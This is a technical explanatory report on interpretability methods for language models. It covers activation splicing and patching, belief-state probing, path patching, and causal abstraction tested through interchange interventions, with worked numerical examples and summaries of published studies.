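# Splicing activations across contexts: what synthesized internal states show about how language models represent situations

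## What it means to splice a model's internal state

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. In doing so, it computes millions of intermediate numbers called activations, a word also used for a vector (an ordered list) of these numbers. A researcher can record activations during one run of a model, interrupt a second run on a different text, overwrite some of its activations with the recorded ones, and let the second run continue. The result is a spliced state, an internal state that combines activations from two or more runs. Researchers make such states mainly to find out how a model represents the situation a text describes. They could also use splicing to put a model into a test situation without describing that situation in words.

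Steering is similar to splicing, but the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations instead of copying in activations from another context. Both methods produce a "synthesized state", which is any internal state that comes from an intervention and not from reading text alone.

### How a transformer processes a text

Most current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are rare. In an example from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, "highest" becomes "high" and "est". The model turns each token into a vector, often thousands of numbers long, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors at all positions. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,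 a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer's update like this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention has added its output but before the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) has. The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The plus signs show that each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so whatever layer 5 adds at the word "cup" can still be there at layer 25.

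Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it may read from, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted mix of values to the current position's stream. So a position's key determines which queries match it, and its value determines what it contributes when they do.

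In models that generate text, a mask blocks information from flowing from later positions to earlier ones, so the vector at "cup" depends only on the text up to and including that word. If a story mentions a cup and gives its colour a sentence later, the vector at "cup" has no information about the stated colour. For the same reason, the keys and values at a position don't change as the text grows, so software usually computes them once and stores them. Later positions get information from "cup" only through its stored keys and values, one set for each head in each layer.

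The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. Experimenters often measure the difference between two logits, such as "blue" minus "red", because it shows shifts too small to change the model's top answer.

### A cup, a key and two runs

Here is an invented example. One story reads: "Anna left a brass key in the drawer and a red cup on the table." The other reads: "Anna left a steel key in the drawer and a blue cup on the table." The experimenter wants to alter the run on the first story, which makes it the recipient run. The run on the second story supplies the activations and is the donor run. (Papers also call the recipient the base or target, and the donor the source.)

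She runs the donor story through a 30-layer model and saves the vector at "cup" after layer 15. Then she runs the recipient story with a question appended, and when the computation has finished layer 15 she overwrites the vector at "cup" with the saved one. In notation close to that of Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, the step is

$$h^{\ell}_{t,i} \leftarrow h^{\ell}_{s,i}$$

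with $t$ for target, $s$ for source, $i$ for the position and $\ell$ for the layer. From layer 16 upwards, the words of the question read keys and values computed from the donor's cup. In layers 1 to 15 they have already read the recipient's. (Copying at several layers, or overwriting the stored keys and values directly, are variants of the same move.)

She asks "What colour is the cup?" and, in a separate run with the same splice, "What is the key made of?" Several things can happen:

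- Blue and brass. The copied vector carried the cup's colour, the model used it, and the key stayed as it was.
- Red and brass. The splice had no visible effect. This doesn't show that the "cup" vector lacks the colour, since the word "red" still sits at its own position in the recipient run and the model can read the colour from there. The question may also have picked up the colour before layer 16.
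- Blue and steel. The vector brought more than the cup with it. That is possible here because the donor story mentions the steel key before the cup.
- Green, or gibberish. The splice probably damaged the run.

The experimenter needs the question about the key to tell whether the splice changed only the cup's colour or switched the model to the donor story entirely. This check would be much weaker if the cup came first in both stories, because the donor's "cup" vector could not then contain any information about the steel key.

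Nobody wrote a story with a brass key and a blue cup, but the experimenter could write one and compare the model's run on it with the spliced run. The two internal states will still differ, at least at the position of the colour word, which holds red in one and blue in the other. It is harder to determine whether any text would produce a given spliced state. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, performed an early splice of this kind on descriptions of beakers of coloured liquid and noted that the mixed state "was not derived from any real input text".

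### Three meanings of "belief state"

If the model answers "blue" and "brass", we can naturally describe it as now believing the cup is blue. "Belief state" has at least three meanings in the relevant literature, and a finding about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

One account of information states comes from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics and logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics*, one approach treats the meaning of a sentence as a kind of action that modifies the receiver's information state. Li and colleagues define a situation as a complete specification of which objects have which properties and relations, and an information state as the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A statement is true in the information state if it holds in every one of those situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown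 otherwise. For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes it false that the chest contains an apple, although the sentence never mentions apples, and leaves open whether someone has eaten the apple. These definitions don't require any particular psychological theory. *Dynamic Semantics* cautions that the general framework leaves open what information states are, and that they could even include the interpreter's surroundings.

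A Bayesian belief state puts probabilities on the possibilities. The possibilities are hidden states of whatever process generates the text, so they can include things that are no part of the described scene, such as who is writing and in what genre. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the update rule. If $\eta$ is a row of probabilities over hidden states, and entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting token $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$, then after seeing $x$ the new belief state is

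$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, just adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to one.

One simple source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who doesn't know the phase starts by giving each of the three phases probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. Either it was the fixed 1 (weight 1/3) or it was the random bit landing on 1 (weight 1/6), so the observer now gives probability 2/3 to "a random bit comes next" and 1/3 to "a 0 comes next". If another 1 arrives, it must be the random bit, so the observer knows that the next token is 0.

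Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources of this type and looked for the belief states in the residual stream. For a source with three hidden states, theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal pattern, and they found it in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional stream. Another source had 36 belief states, many of which call for the same next-token prediction. The model's activations still distinguished these states, so they held more information about the source than predicting the next token required. Distances between activations matched distances between the true belief states closely ($R^2$ = 0.95) but matched distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2$ = 0.31).

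In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They fed it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions settled close to the true curve, and its activations lay along smooth, bent surfaces, with positions corresponding to the curve's mean and spread.

The third meaning concerns characters. Suppose Anna leaves the room and Ben moves the key from the drawer into the cup. Anna still believes it is in the drawer. A model that follows the story has to represent both the key's actual location and the belief it attributes to Anna. A splice that changes where the model predicts Anna will look may or may not also change where the model represents the key as being.

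In this report, "belief state" means whatever in a model's activations determines what the model treats as true of the current situation, unless a narrower meaning is given. The term does not imply that a model believes things the way a person does.

### Reading information out and intervening on it

Both belief-state results above came from reading activations without changing them. The standard tool for this is the linear probe. A researcher records activation vectors $h$ for many texts, labels each with the property of interest (such as the cup's colour), and trains a simple classifier $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ to predict the label. $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ converts the raw result into a prediction. High accuracy on new texts means that a simple classifier can recover the property from the activations. Probes can recover a lot of information. Li and colleagues trained one on a model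 that had read transcripts of text-adventure games. The probe got every listed fact about the game world right for 53.8% of the contexts, compared with 9.7% for guessing that nothing had changed since the start.

But a probe shows only that someone outside the model can extract the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether this means the model uses it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with about 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and did about as well as they did on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers used random word vectors instead,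 accuracy fell to just above 60% in most cases. A probe can therefore detect information that is left over from an earlier stage of processing.

Huang and Chang compared probing with splicing in an image model trained to count objects. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the vectors at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those vectors from one run into another had no effect. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but copying an object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image containing the same object changed the model's count from one to two. So a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the model uses the information in those vectors.

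The evidence for language models is a bit messier. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models texts that assign values to named keys, followed by filler, and then asked for one of the values. When Qwen2.5-3B picked the wrong value, a probe on its final-layer vector found the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The researchers describe the information as present but not used. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows, however, that a probe can beat the model's top answer even when the information has reached the output scores. Suppose a fact $Z$ is 0 or 1, and the model scores its two candidate answers as 0 and $Z-2$. The first candidate always wins, so the top answer reveals nothing about $Z$, but the second score reveals $Z$ exactly.

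A probe can also detect something real and still mislead about which features affect the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model answered true-or-false questions under an instruction to lie. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector into a sum of features, only a few of them active at a time. They ranked these features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

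For these reasons, researchers intervene on the model. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a probe as a source of hypotheses and testing them causally. One test deletes the direction the probe reads and checks whether behaviour changes, but if nothing changes, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Another test, a narrow splice, copies into the recipient only the part of the donor's vector that lies in the probe's directions, then checks whether the recipient's output moves towards the donor's.

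### What a successful splice leaves open

Suppose the cup experiment gives blue and brass across hundreds of stories. That result alone would not show that the model's picture of the situation is modular, in the sense that it stores the cup's colour as a separate part that can be swapped without changing the rest. Huang and Chang found that middle-layer vectors moved the count towards the donor's but did not reliably transfer it. When they copied one object's vector from a three-object image into a one-object image, the model answered two. An effect in the right direction can come from something other than the variable the experimenter has in mind. Half of the question here is what a successful splice does show about the model's representations.

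We also need to know whether a spliced state is a fair test of the model. Sarfati and colleagues ran into this problem with steering. They took runs on numbers averaging 300 and added a fraction of the difference between the average activations for 700 and for 300, aiming for predictions centred on 500. The centre moved as intended, but the predictions spread out much more than they should have. This happened because the straight line between the two averages leaves the curved region where the model's activations normally lie. Following the curve largely avoided the problem. Unlike a steered activation, each vector copied in a splice comes from a real run, but the combination is still new to the model.

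How much this matters depends on the experimenter's goal. A splice that no text could reproduce might still show where a model stores the colour of the cup, but it could be a poor guide to what the model would do if given text stating that the cup was blue.

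## Activation patching: copying internal values from one run into another

The cup experiment copied one vector, at one word, after one layer. Researchers call this kind of copying activation patching. They usually repeat it across layers, positions and many pairs of texts, and score how much each patch changes the output. The scores show where in the network the difference between two texts affects the answer.

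### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a simple version, which goes like this:

1. Choose two similar prompts that lead to different answers, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Choose a site, meaning the activations to copy.
3. Run the model on the donor prompt (the Louvre) and save its activations.
4. Run it on the recipient prompt (the Colosseum), overwriting the activations at the site with the saved ones.
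5. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the unpatched run.
6. Repeat for every other site of interest.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Copying doesn't change anything the two runs share, so the Louvre pair can reveal where the model handles the landmark but not where it registers that the sentence is in English. To find where it registers the language, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version. To find what makes the model retrieve a city rather than a country, they suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

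The prompts usually also have to line up token by token, or the saved vector is copied to the wrong word. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, started with 190 sentence pairs that each used one word in two unrelated senses. Alignment and other checks left them with 66 to 86 pairs, depending on the model. One pair was "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". In a model that reads left to right, the vector at "bank" is identical in these two sentences, so only a patch at a later position could transfer the difference in meaning.

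Sites vary in size. The residual stream at one layer and position contains everything the model has accumulated there. The output of one attention head or MLP is only that component's contribution, and a single neuron is smaller still. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and narrowing down to smaller sites.

### Scoring a patch

A common score divides the change the patch caused by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs. If LD is the logit difference, here "Paris" minus "Rome", the normalized effect is

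$$e = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the ordinary run on the Louvre, -2.0 in the altered run on the Colosseum, and 1.0 when the altered run receives one vector from the ordinary one. Then

$$e = \frac{1.0 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{3.0}{5.0} = 0.6$$

The patch closed 60% of the gap, for a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means that the patched run matches the donor, though scores outside this range are possible. "Paris" is now more likely than "Rome", but only by a factor of about 2.7, compared with about 20 in the ordinary run. Checking only which city the model prefers would miss this difference and count the patch as a complete success.

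### Where the method comes from

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from a branch of statistics that studies how a treatment produces its effect. If a drug prevents strokes, for example, a statistician may ask how much of the benefit comes from lower blood pressure, the intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables to study gender bias in language models.

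Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, then used a procedure they called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and restored one internal vector at a time to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

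*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) changed the names in the prompt instead of adding noise. It studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It found a circuit of 26 heads, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to "name mover" heads, which then copy "Mary" rather than "John" to the output. Much of the later work on patching uses this circuit as its test case.

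### Restoring and corrupting patches

Papers often call the run that shows the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other run "corrupted". A restoring patch (or denoising) copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test which ones bring the behaviour back. A corrupting patch (or noising) copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test which ones break it. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component.

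Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two small circuits. In each, component C reads from components A and B and determines the answer. A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. C needs both of them in the AND circuit, but only one in the OR circuit.

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A on, B off: the answer stays wrong | A off, B on: the answer breaks |
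| C = A OR B | A on, B off: the answer comes back | A off, B on: the answer survives |

In the AND circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient, so only the corrupting patch detects it. In the OR circuit, A is sufficient but not necessary, so only the restoring patch does. An experimenter who patches single components in one direction can therefore miss half of the mechanism and see no sign of the omission.

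In the cup experiment, neither story is corrupted, and one splice tests both sufficiency and necessity. If the model still answers "red", the blue cup's vector was not sufficient for "blue", and the red cup's vector was not necessary for "red". An OR circuit would produce this result if the model can read the colour from either "cup" or the word "red".

A restoring patch can also succeed when the patched component doesn't produce the answer alone, because its value from the clean run already reflects what earlier layers computed. Restoring C brings back the answer in both circuits, even though C depends entirely on A and B.

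### Recomputing later activations or freezing them

After a patch, experimenters usually let all later layers recompute, so the patch has its full effect. They can also freeze some later activations at their pre-patch values, which blocks any effect the patch would have through them.

A small network shows the difference. It has the same shape as an example in Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, but the numbers are invented. An early component computes $m = 2x$. A later one squares the sum of $m$ and $x$, and the output adds everything up:

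$$Y = (m+x)^2 + m + x$$

For $x=1$, $m$ is 2 and the later component gives 9, so $Y = 12$. For $x=0$ everything is 0. Now copy $m=0$ from the second run into the first:

- If the later component recomputes, it gives 1, and $Y = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2$. The output has dropped by 10.
- If the experimenter freezes the later component at 9, then $Y = 9 + 0 + 1 = 10$. The output has dropped by 2, which is the early component's direct effect.
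- If only the later component receives the new $m$, while the final sum keeps the old one, then $Y = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. The output has dropped by 8, which is the effect through the later component.

The last version is path patching, which changes what one component sends to a chosen receiver and leaves its other connections unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced it to separate attention heads that write to the output directly from those that affect it through other heads. They patched the routes from a head to its receiver that bypass all other heads, then recomputed everything after the receiver.

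Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths, so that a researcher can state a complete hypothesis about which paths matter, feed all the others a different input and measure how much the output changes. They tried this on "induction" heads, which continue a repeated pattern. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", these heads make "athan" more likely. In a two-layer model, the standard account of how these heads get their information explained only 28.2% of their effect on the model's loss. Adding routes in which first-layer heads pass along information from the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6%, which still left about half of the effect unexplained.

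Meng and colleagues used freezing to check that MLPs matter for recalling facts. They restored a clean vector at the subject's name but held the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring vectors in higher layers still had most of its original effect. Freezing attention made much less difference. This suggests that the early vectors influence the answer mainly through MLPs in the middle layers.

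Recomputing the later activations is the natural choice when a splice is meant to put the model in a new situation, because the experimenter wants to know what the model does with a blue cup. Freezing activations is useful for tracing how the patched value affects the output, but it adds another mismatch between parts of the network.

### Choosing prompts and metrics

The results can depend heavily on how the experimenter alters the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the fact-recall experiment but replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. They suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. In the sentences about John and Mary, the name mover heads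 normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers gave a normalized effect of 1.04 after a name swap and 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible.

The results also depend on which words the experimenter replaces. Replacing the second "John" missed most of the name mover heads, while replacing the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every variant of the method.

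Both guides prefer logit differences to probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the experiment missed a head that noticeably hurts performance. However, the logit difference can rise just because a patch lowered the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and checking the two answers separately. This adds little computation, since most of it goes into running the model.

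### Uses in 2026

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used patching, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, to test whether a model works out its confidence in an answer before it has to state it. They replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages, then restored single vectors at other positions. Restoring the line break right after the answer partly recovered the original confidence, with the strongest effect at layer 25. Restoring the colon where the model is about to state its confidence worked only from about layer 30. Restoring the token after the line break, their control, had no effect. The order of these layers suggests that the model forms the estimate near the answer and retrieves it later. The near-complete recovery at the colon in late layers is weaker evidence, since the model produces its output directly from that vector.

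They also swapped line-break vectors between questions. A low-confidence donor lowered the stated confidence of a high-confidence recipient, and the reverse swap raised it. They compared these swaps with swaps between questions of equal confidence, which produced smaller shifts. This control is worth copying because it separates the effect of the donor's confidence from the disruption that any vector from a different question might cause.

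The donor can also be another version of the model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, patched activations between versions of a model before and after fine-tuning, on the same prompts. The model had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Fine-tuning changed the answers in the two models he traced stage by stage. From the middle layers on, the activations at positions after the text carried this change, while those at the text itself did not.

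### Backup components and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such self-repair makes up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 1.0 to the logit difference lowers the total by only 0.3. A small effect from a corrupting patch is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

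An obvious response is to patch several sites together. Wang and colleagues did this to test whether their 26-head circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared how the two performed. Performance was similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same function. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete.

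### Interaction effects

Self-repair is one case of a more general problem: a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how this enters the measurements. Let $m$ be the patched component's value and $b$ everything that reaches the output around it, with subscript 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

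$$\text{restoring effect} = Y(m_1,b_0) - Y(m_0,b_0)$$

$$\text{corrupting effect} = Y(m_1,b_1) - Y(m_0,b_1)$$

The interaction is the corrupting effect minus the restoring effect. For the AND circuit the effects are 1 and 0, so the interaction is +1, while for the OR circuit it is -1. In the small network above, with $x=1$ as the clean input and $x=0$ as the corrupted one, the corrupting effect is $12-2=10$ and the restoring effect is $6-0=6$, so the interaction is 4. Both effects are valid measurements, so no single number describes how much the early component contributes.

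Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three factors: how far the patched component moves between the two runs, how far the rest moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation is a straight-line function, there is no interaction. In the small network, the three factors are 2, 1 and 2, and their product is exactly 4. Halving the clean input to $x=0.5$ halves both distances and cuts the interaction to 1.

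The same pattern appears in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by restoring effect and again by corrupting effect, then compared the two rankings. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996). When the corrupted prompt replaced John and Mary with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. One name mover head ranked first by restoring effect (2.58) and twelfth by corrupting effect (0.29).

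This matters for the more ambitious splices. Two stories that differ in who is speaking and what everyone knows are probably much further apart than two that differ only in the colour of a cup, so the result of a patch between them may depend on the recipient run as much as on what the experimenter copied.

Parts patched together also interact with one another, so patching more sites doesn't remove interactions. In GPT-2 small, disabling the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help while the circuit is intact and push towards the wrong name when it is disabled. Similarly, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together typically had a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first and attributing a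 joint result to the whole group.

A large patch can also reveal little. If the experimenter replaces the residual stream at every position after some layer, the model produces the donor's output, and she learns nothing about where the model keeps the colour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest measuring the interactions and using them as evidence of how components depend on each other. Measuring them all would require testing combinations of components, and current models have far too many combinations to test. Patching in both directions is a partial check that takes little compute. If the two effects agree, the component's contribution depends little on which of the two prompts the rest of the network is processing.

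### Finding a fact and changing it

In GPT-J, patching results barely help predict which layer to edit to change a fact. Meng and colleagues had assumed that the best place to edit a fact is where patching shows the model recalls it. They designed a method that rewrites facts by editing the weights of one middle MLP layer, and it worked well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J. Patching traced many of these facts to layers outside the range that researchers normally edit, yet edits within the range still succeeded. At layer 6, the default choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger patching effect (correlation -0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this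 to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that editing success varied too little for tracing to predict much. At every tested layer except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. However, Hase and colleagues found that tracing also did not predict success with other editing methods, measures of success and models. Tracing did predict success when they changed the task to resemble it, by adding noise to the subject and editing the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

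Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that the inference also fails in the other direction. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 attention heads chosen by a probe. With simple steering vectors, these heads worked much better than random ones, which suggested that truthfulness was located there. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads did just as well. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five could each match the effect of fine-tuning the whole model.

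Patching and editing arguably answer different questions. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as identifying where information takes effect while the model runs, which need not be where the weights store it. An optimized edit can also override the model's normal behavior from many places. A patch has less freedom because it inserts a vector that the model computed on another text. So Wang and Veitch's result counts more heavily against searching for a vector that produces the desired answer than against copying one. But it still limits what copying can show. If pasting in the blue cup's vector makes the model answer "blue", that site can control the answer, but other sites may control it equally well, and the model may ordinarily rely on one of those.

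## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction: testing what the copied parts stand for

A patching score measures how much a copied vector changes the output, but not what the vector stands for. If the blue cup's vector makes the model answer "blue", it may carry the cup's colour, carry the colour of the last object the story mentioned, or just make the word "blue" more likely. To tell these apart, the experimenter can form a hypothesis about what the vector stands for, use it to predict the model's answer after a swap, and check the prediction. Researchers call a patch made for this purpose an interchange intervention.

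### Making the same swap in two places

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a network computes $a+b+c$ correctly, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a+b$ and then adds $c$. This hypothesis is a small causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The test goes like this:

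1. Guess which activations stand for $S$, for example the vector at the second number after layer 6. This guess is the alignment.
2. Pick a recipient, say 2 + 3 + 4, and a donor, say 5 + 1 + 7. Their ordinary answers are 9 and 13.
3. Make the swap in the causal model. $S$ is 5 for the recipient and 6 for the donor, so putting in the donor's value gives 6 + 4 = 10.
4. Make the swap in the network. Copy the chosen activations from the donor run into the recipient run and let later layers recompute.
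5. Compare the two outputs.

Neither run gives 10 on its own. A patch that did nothing would leave the answer at 9, and one that carried over the whole donor problem would give 13.

However, a rival hypothesis also predicts 10. If the network first computes $T = b+c$ and the copied activations stand for $T$, the donor's value is 8 and the answer is 2 + 8 = 10. The two hypotheses agree here because the donor's first and last numbers both exceed the recipient's by 3. If the donor is instead 5 + 1 + 8, swapping $S$ still gives 10 but swapping $T$ gives 11. A single pair of inputs is therefore weak evidence, so experimenters test many pairs.

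The usual summary is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts. Here are five swaps with invented network outputs:

| Recipient | Donor | Prediction if the site holds $a+b$ | Prediction if it holds $b+c$ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 5 + 1 + 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 5 + 1 + 8 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
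| 6 + 2 + 1 | 1 + 3 + 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 1 + 7 + 3 | 2 + 2 + 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 + 4 + 2 | 3 + 1 + 9 | 6 | 14 | 10 |

The first hypothesis matches four of the five outputs, for an IIA of 0.8. The second matches one, for an IIA of 0.2. In the last row, the network still gave the recipient's ordinary answer after the swap.

Unlike a probe, this test depends on what the network uses. If every swap gives the donor's $a+b$ plus the recipient's $c$, whatever the site contains about $c$ doesn't influence the answer. In a 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network built on the language model BERT got 88% of a hard test set right, and an older recurrent design got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT-based network partly follows the tree of logical steps the researchers had used to label the data. The researchers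 found no such structure in the recurrent network.

### The definition of causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the relation these swaps test for. It comes from general work on describing one system at several levels of detail, and researchers have also applied it to weather and to brains. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory for neural networks. In plain steps:

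1. Treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. The network's variables are its activations, and its rules are its layers' computations.
2. Define an intervention as replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value.
3. Give each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations. The groups must not overlap, and some activations may belong to none.
4. For each group, give a function that translates activation values into values of the variable. Whatever the chosen activations are on 5 + 1 + 7, they translate to $S = 6$, because the algorithm gives $S$ that value on that input.
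5. Check that two routes lead to the same result. One route intervenes on the network and translates the outcome. The other translates the input and makes the matching intervention on the algorithm.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $\tau$ the translation, $i$ an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ the matching intervention on the algorithm. The condition is

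$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

If it holds for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that has a match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The algorithm can be far simpler than the network because the translation ignores some activations, treats each group as a single variable, and gives many different activation values the same meaning.

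The fourth step gives a meaning only to activation values that some input produces, so it covers each copied part of a spliced state but may not cover a vector made by steering. The step also fails if two inputs produce identical activations but the algorithm gives them different values of $S$.

Interchange interventions are only some of the possible interventions, so testing them establishes a restricted form of causal abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines this form separately and calls it interchange abstraction.

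Even the restricted relation covers many cases. The theory paper by Geiger and colleagues includes a small network with hand-set weights that reads four shapes. It answers "true" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair matches. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Swapping one of the two intermediate variables gives 6,561 combinations of recipient and donor, and swapping both from separate donors gives 531,441. The researchers provide code that checks them all. Nobody can check every combination for a language model, so experimenters test a sample.

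In practice, researchers also typically have to specify the full causal model before they can start, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes. This is easy for a sum but hard for a story about a cup and a key, where they would have to write down every variable that might affect the answers to the questions they plan to ask.

### Partial matches

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so the theory includes approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a way to score how close the two results are after one intervention, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to combine the scores. For IIA, a matching output scores 1, any other scores 0, and the scores are averaged. IIA therefore depends on which pairs the researcher samples. If donor and recipient are always the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

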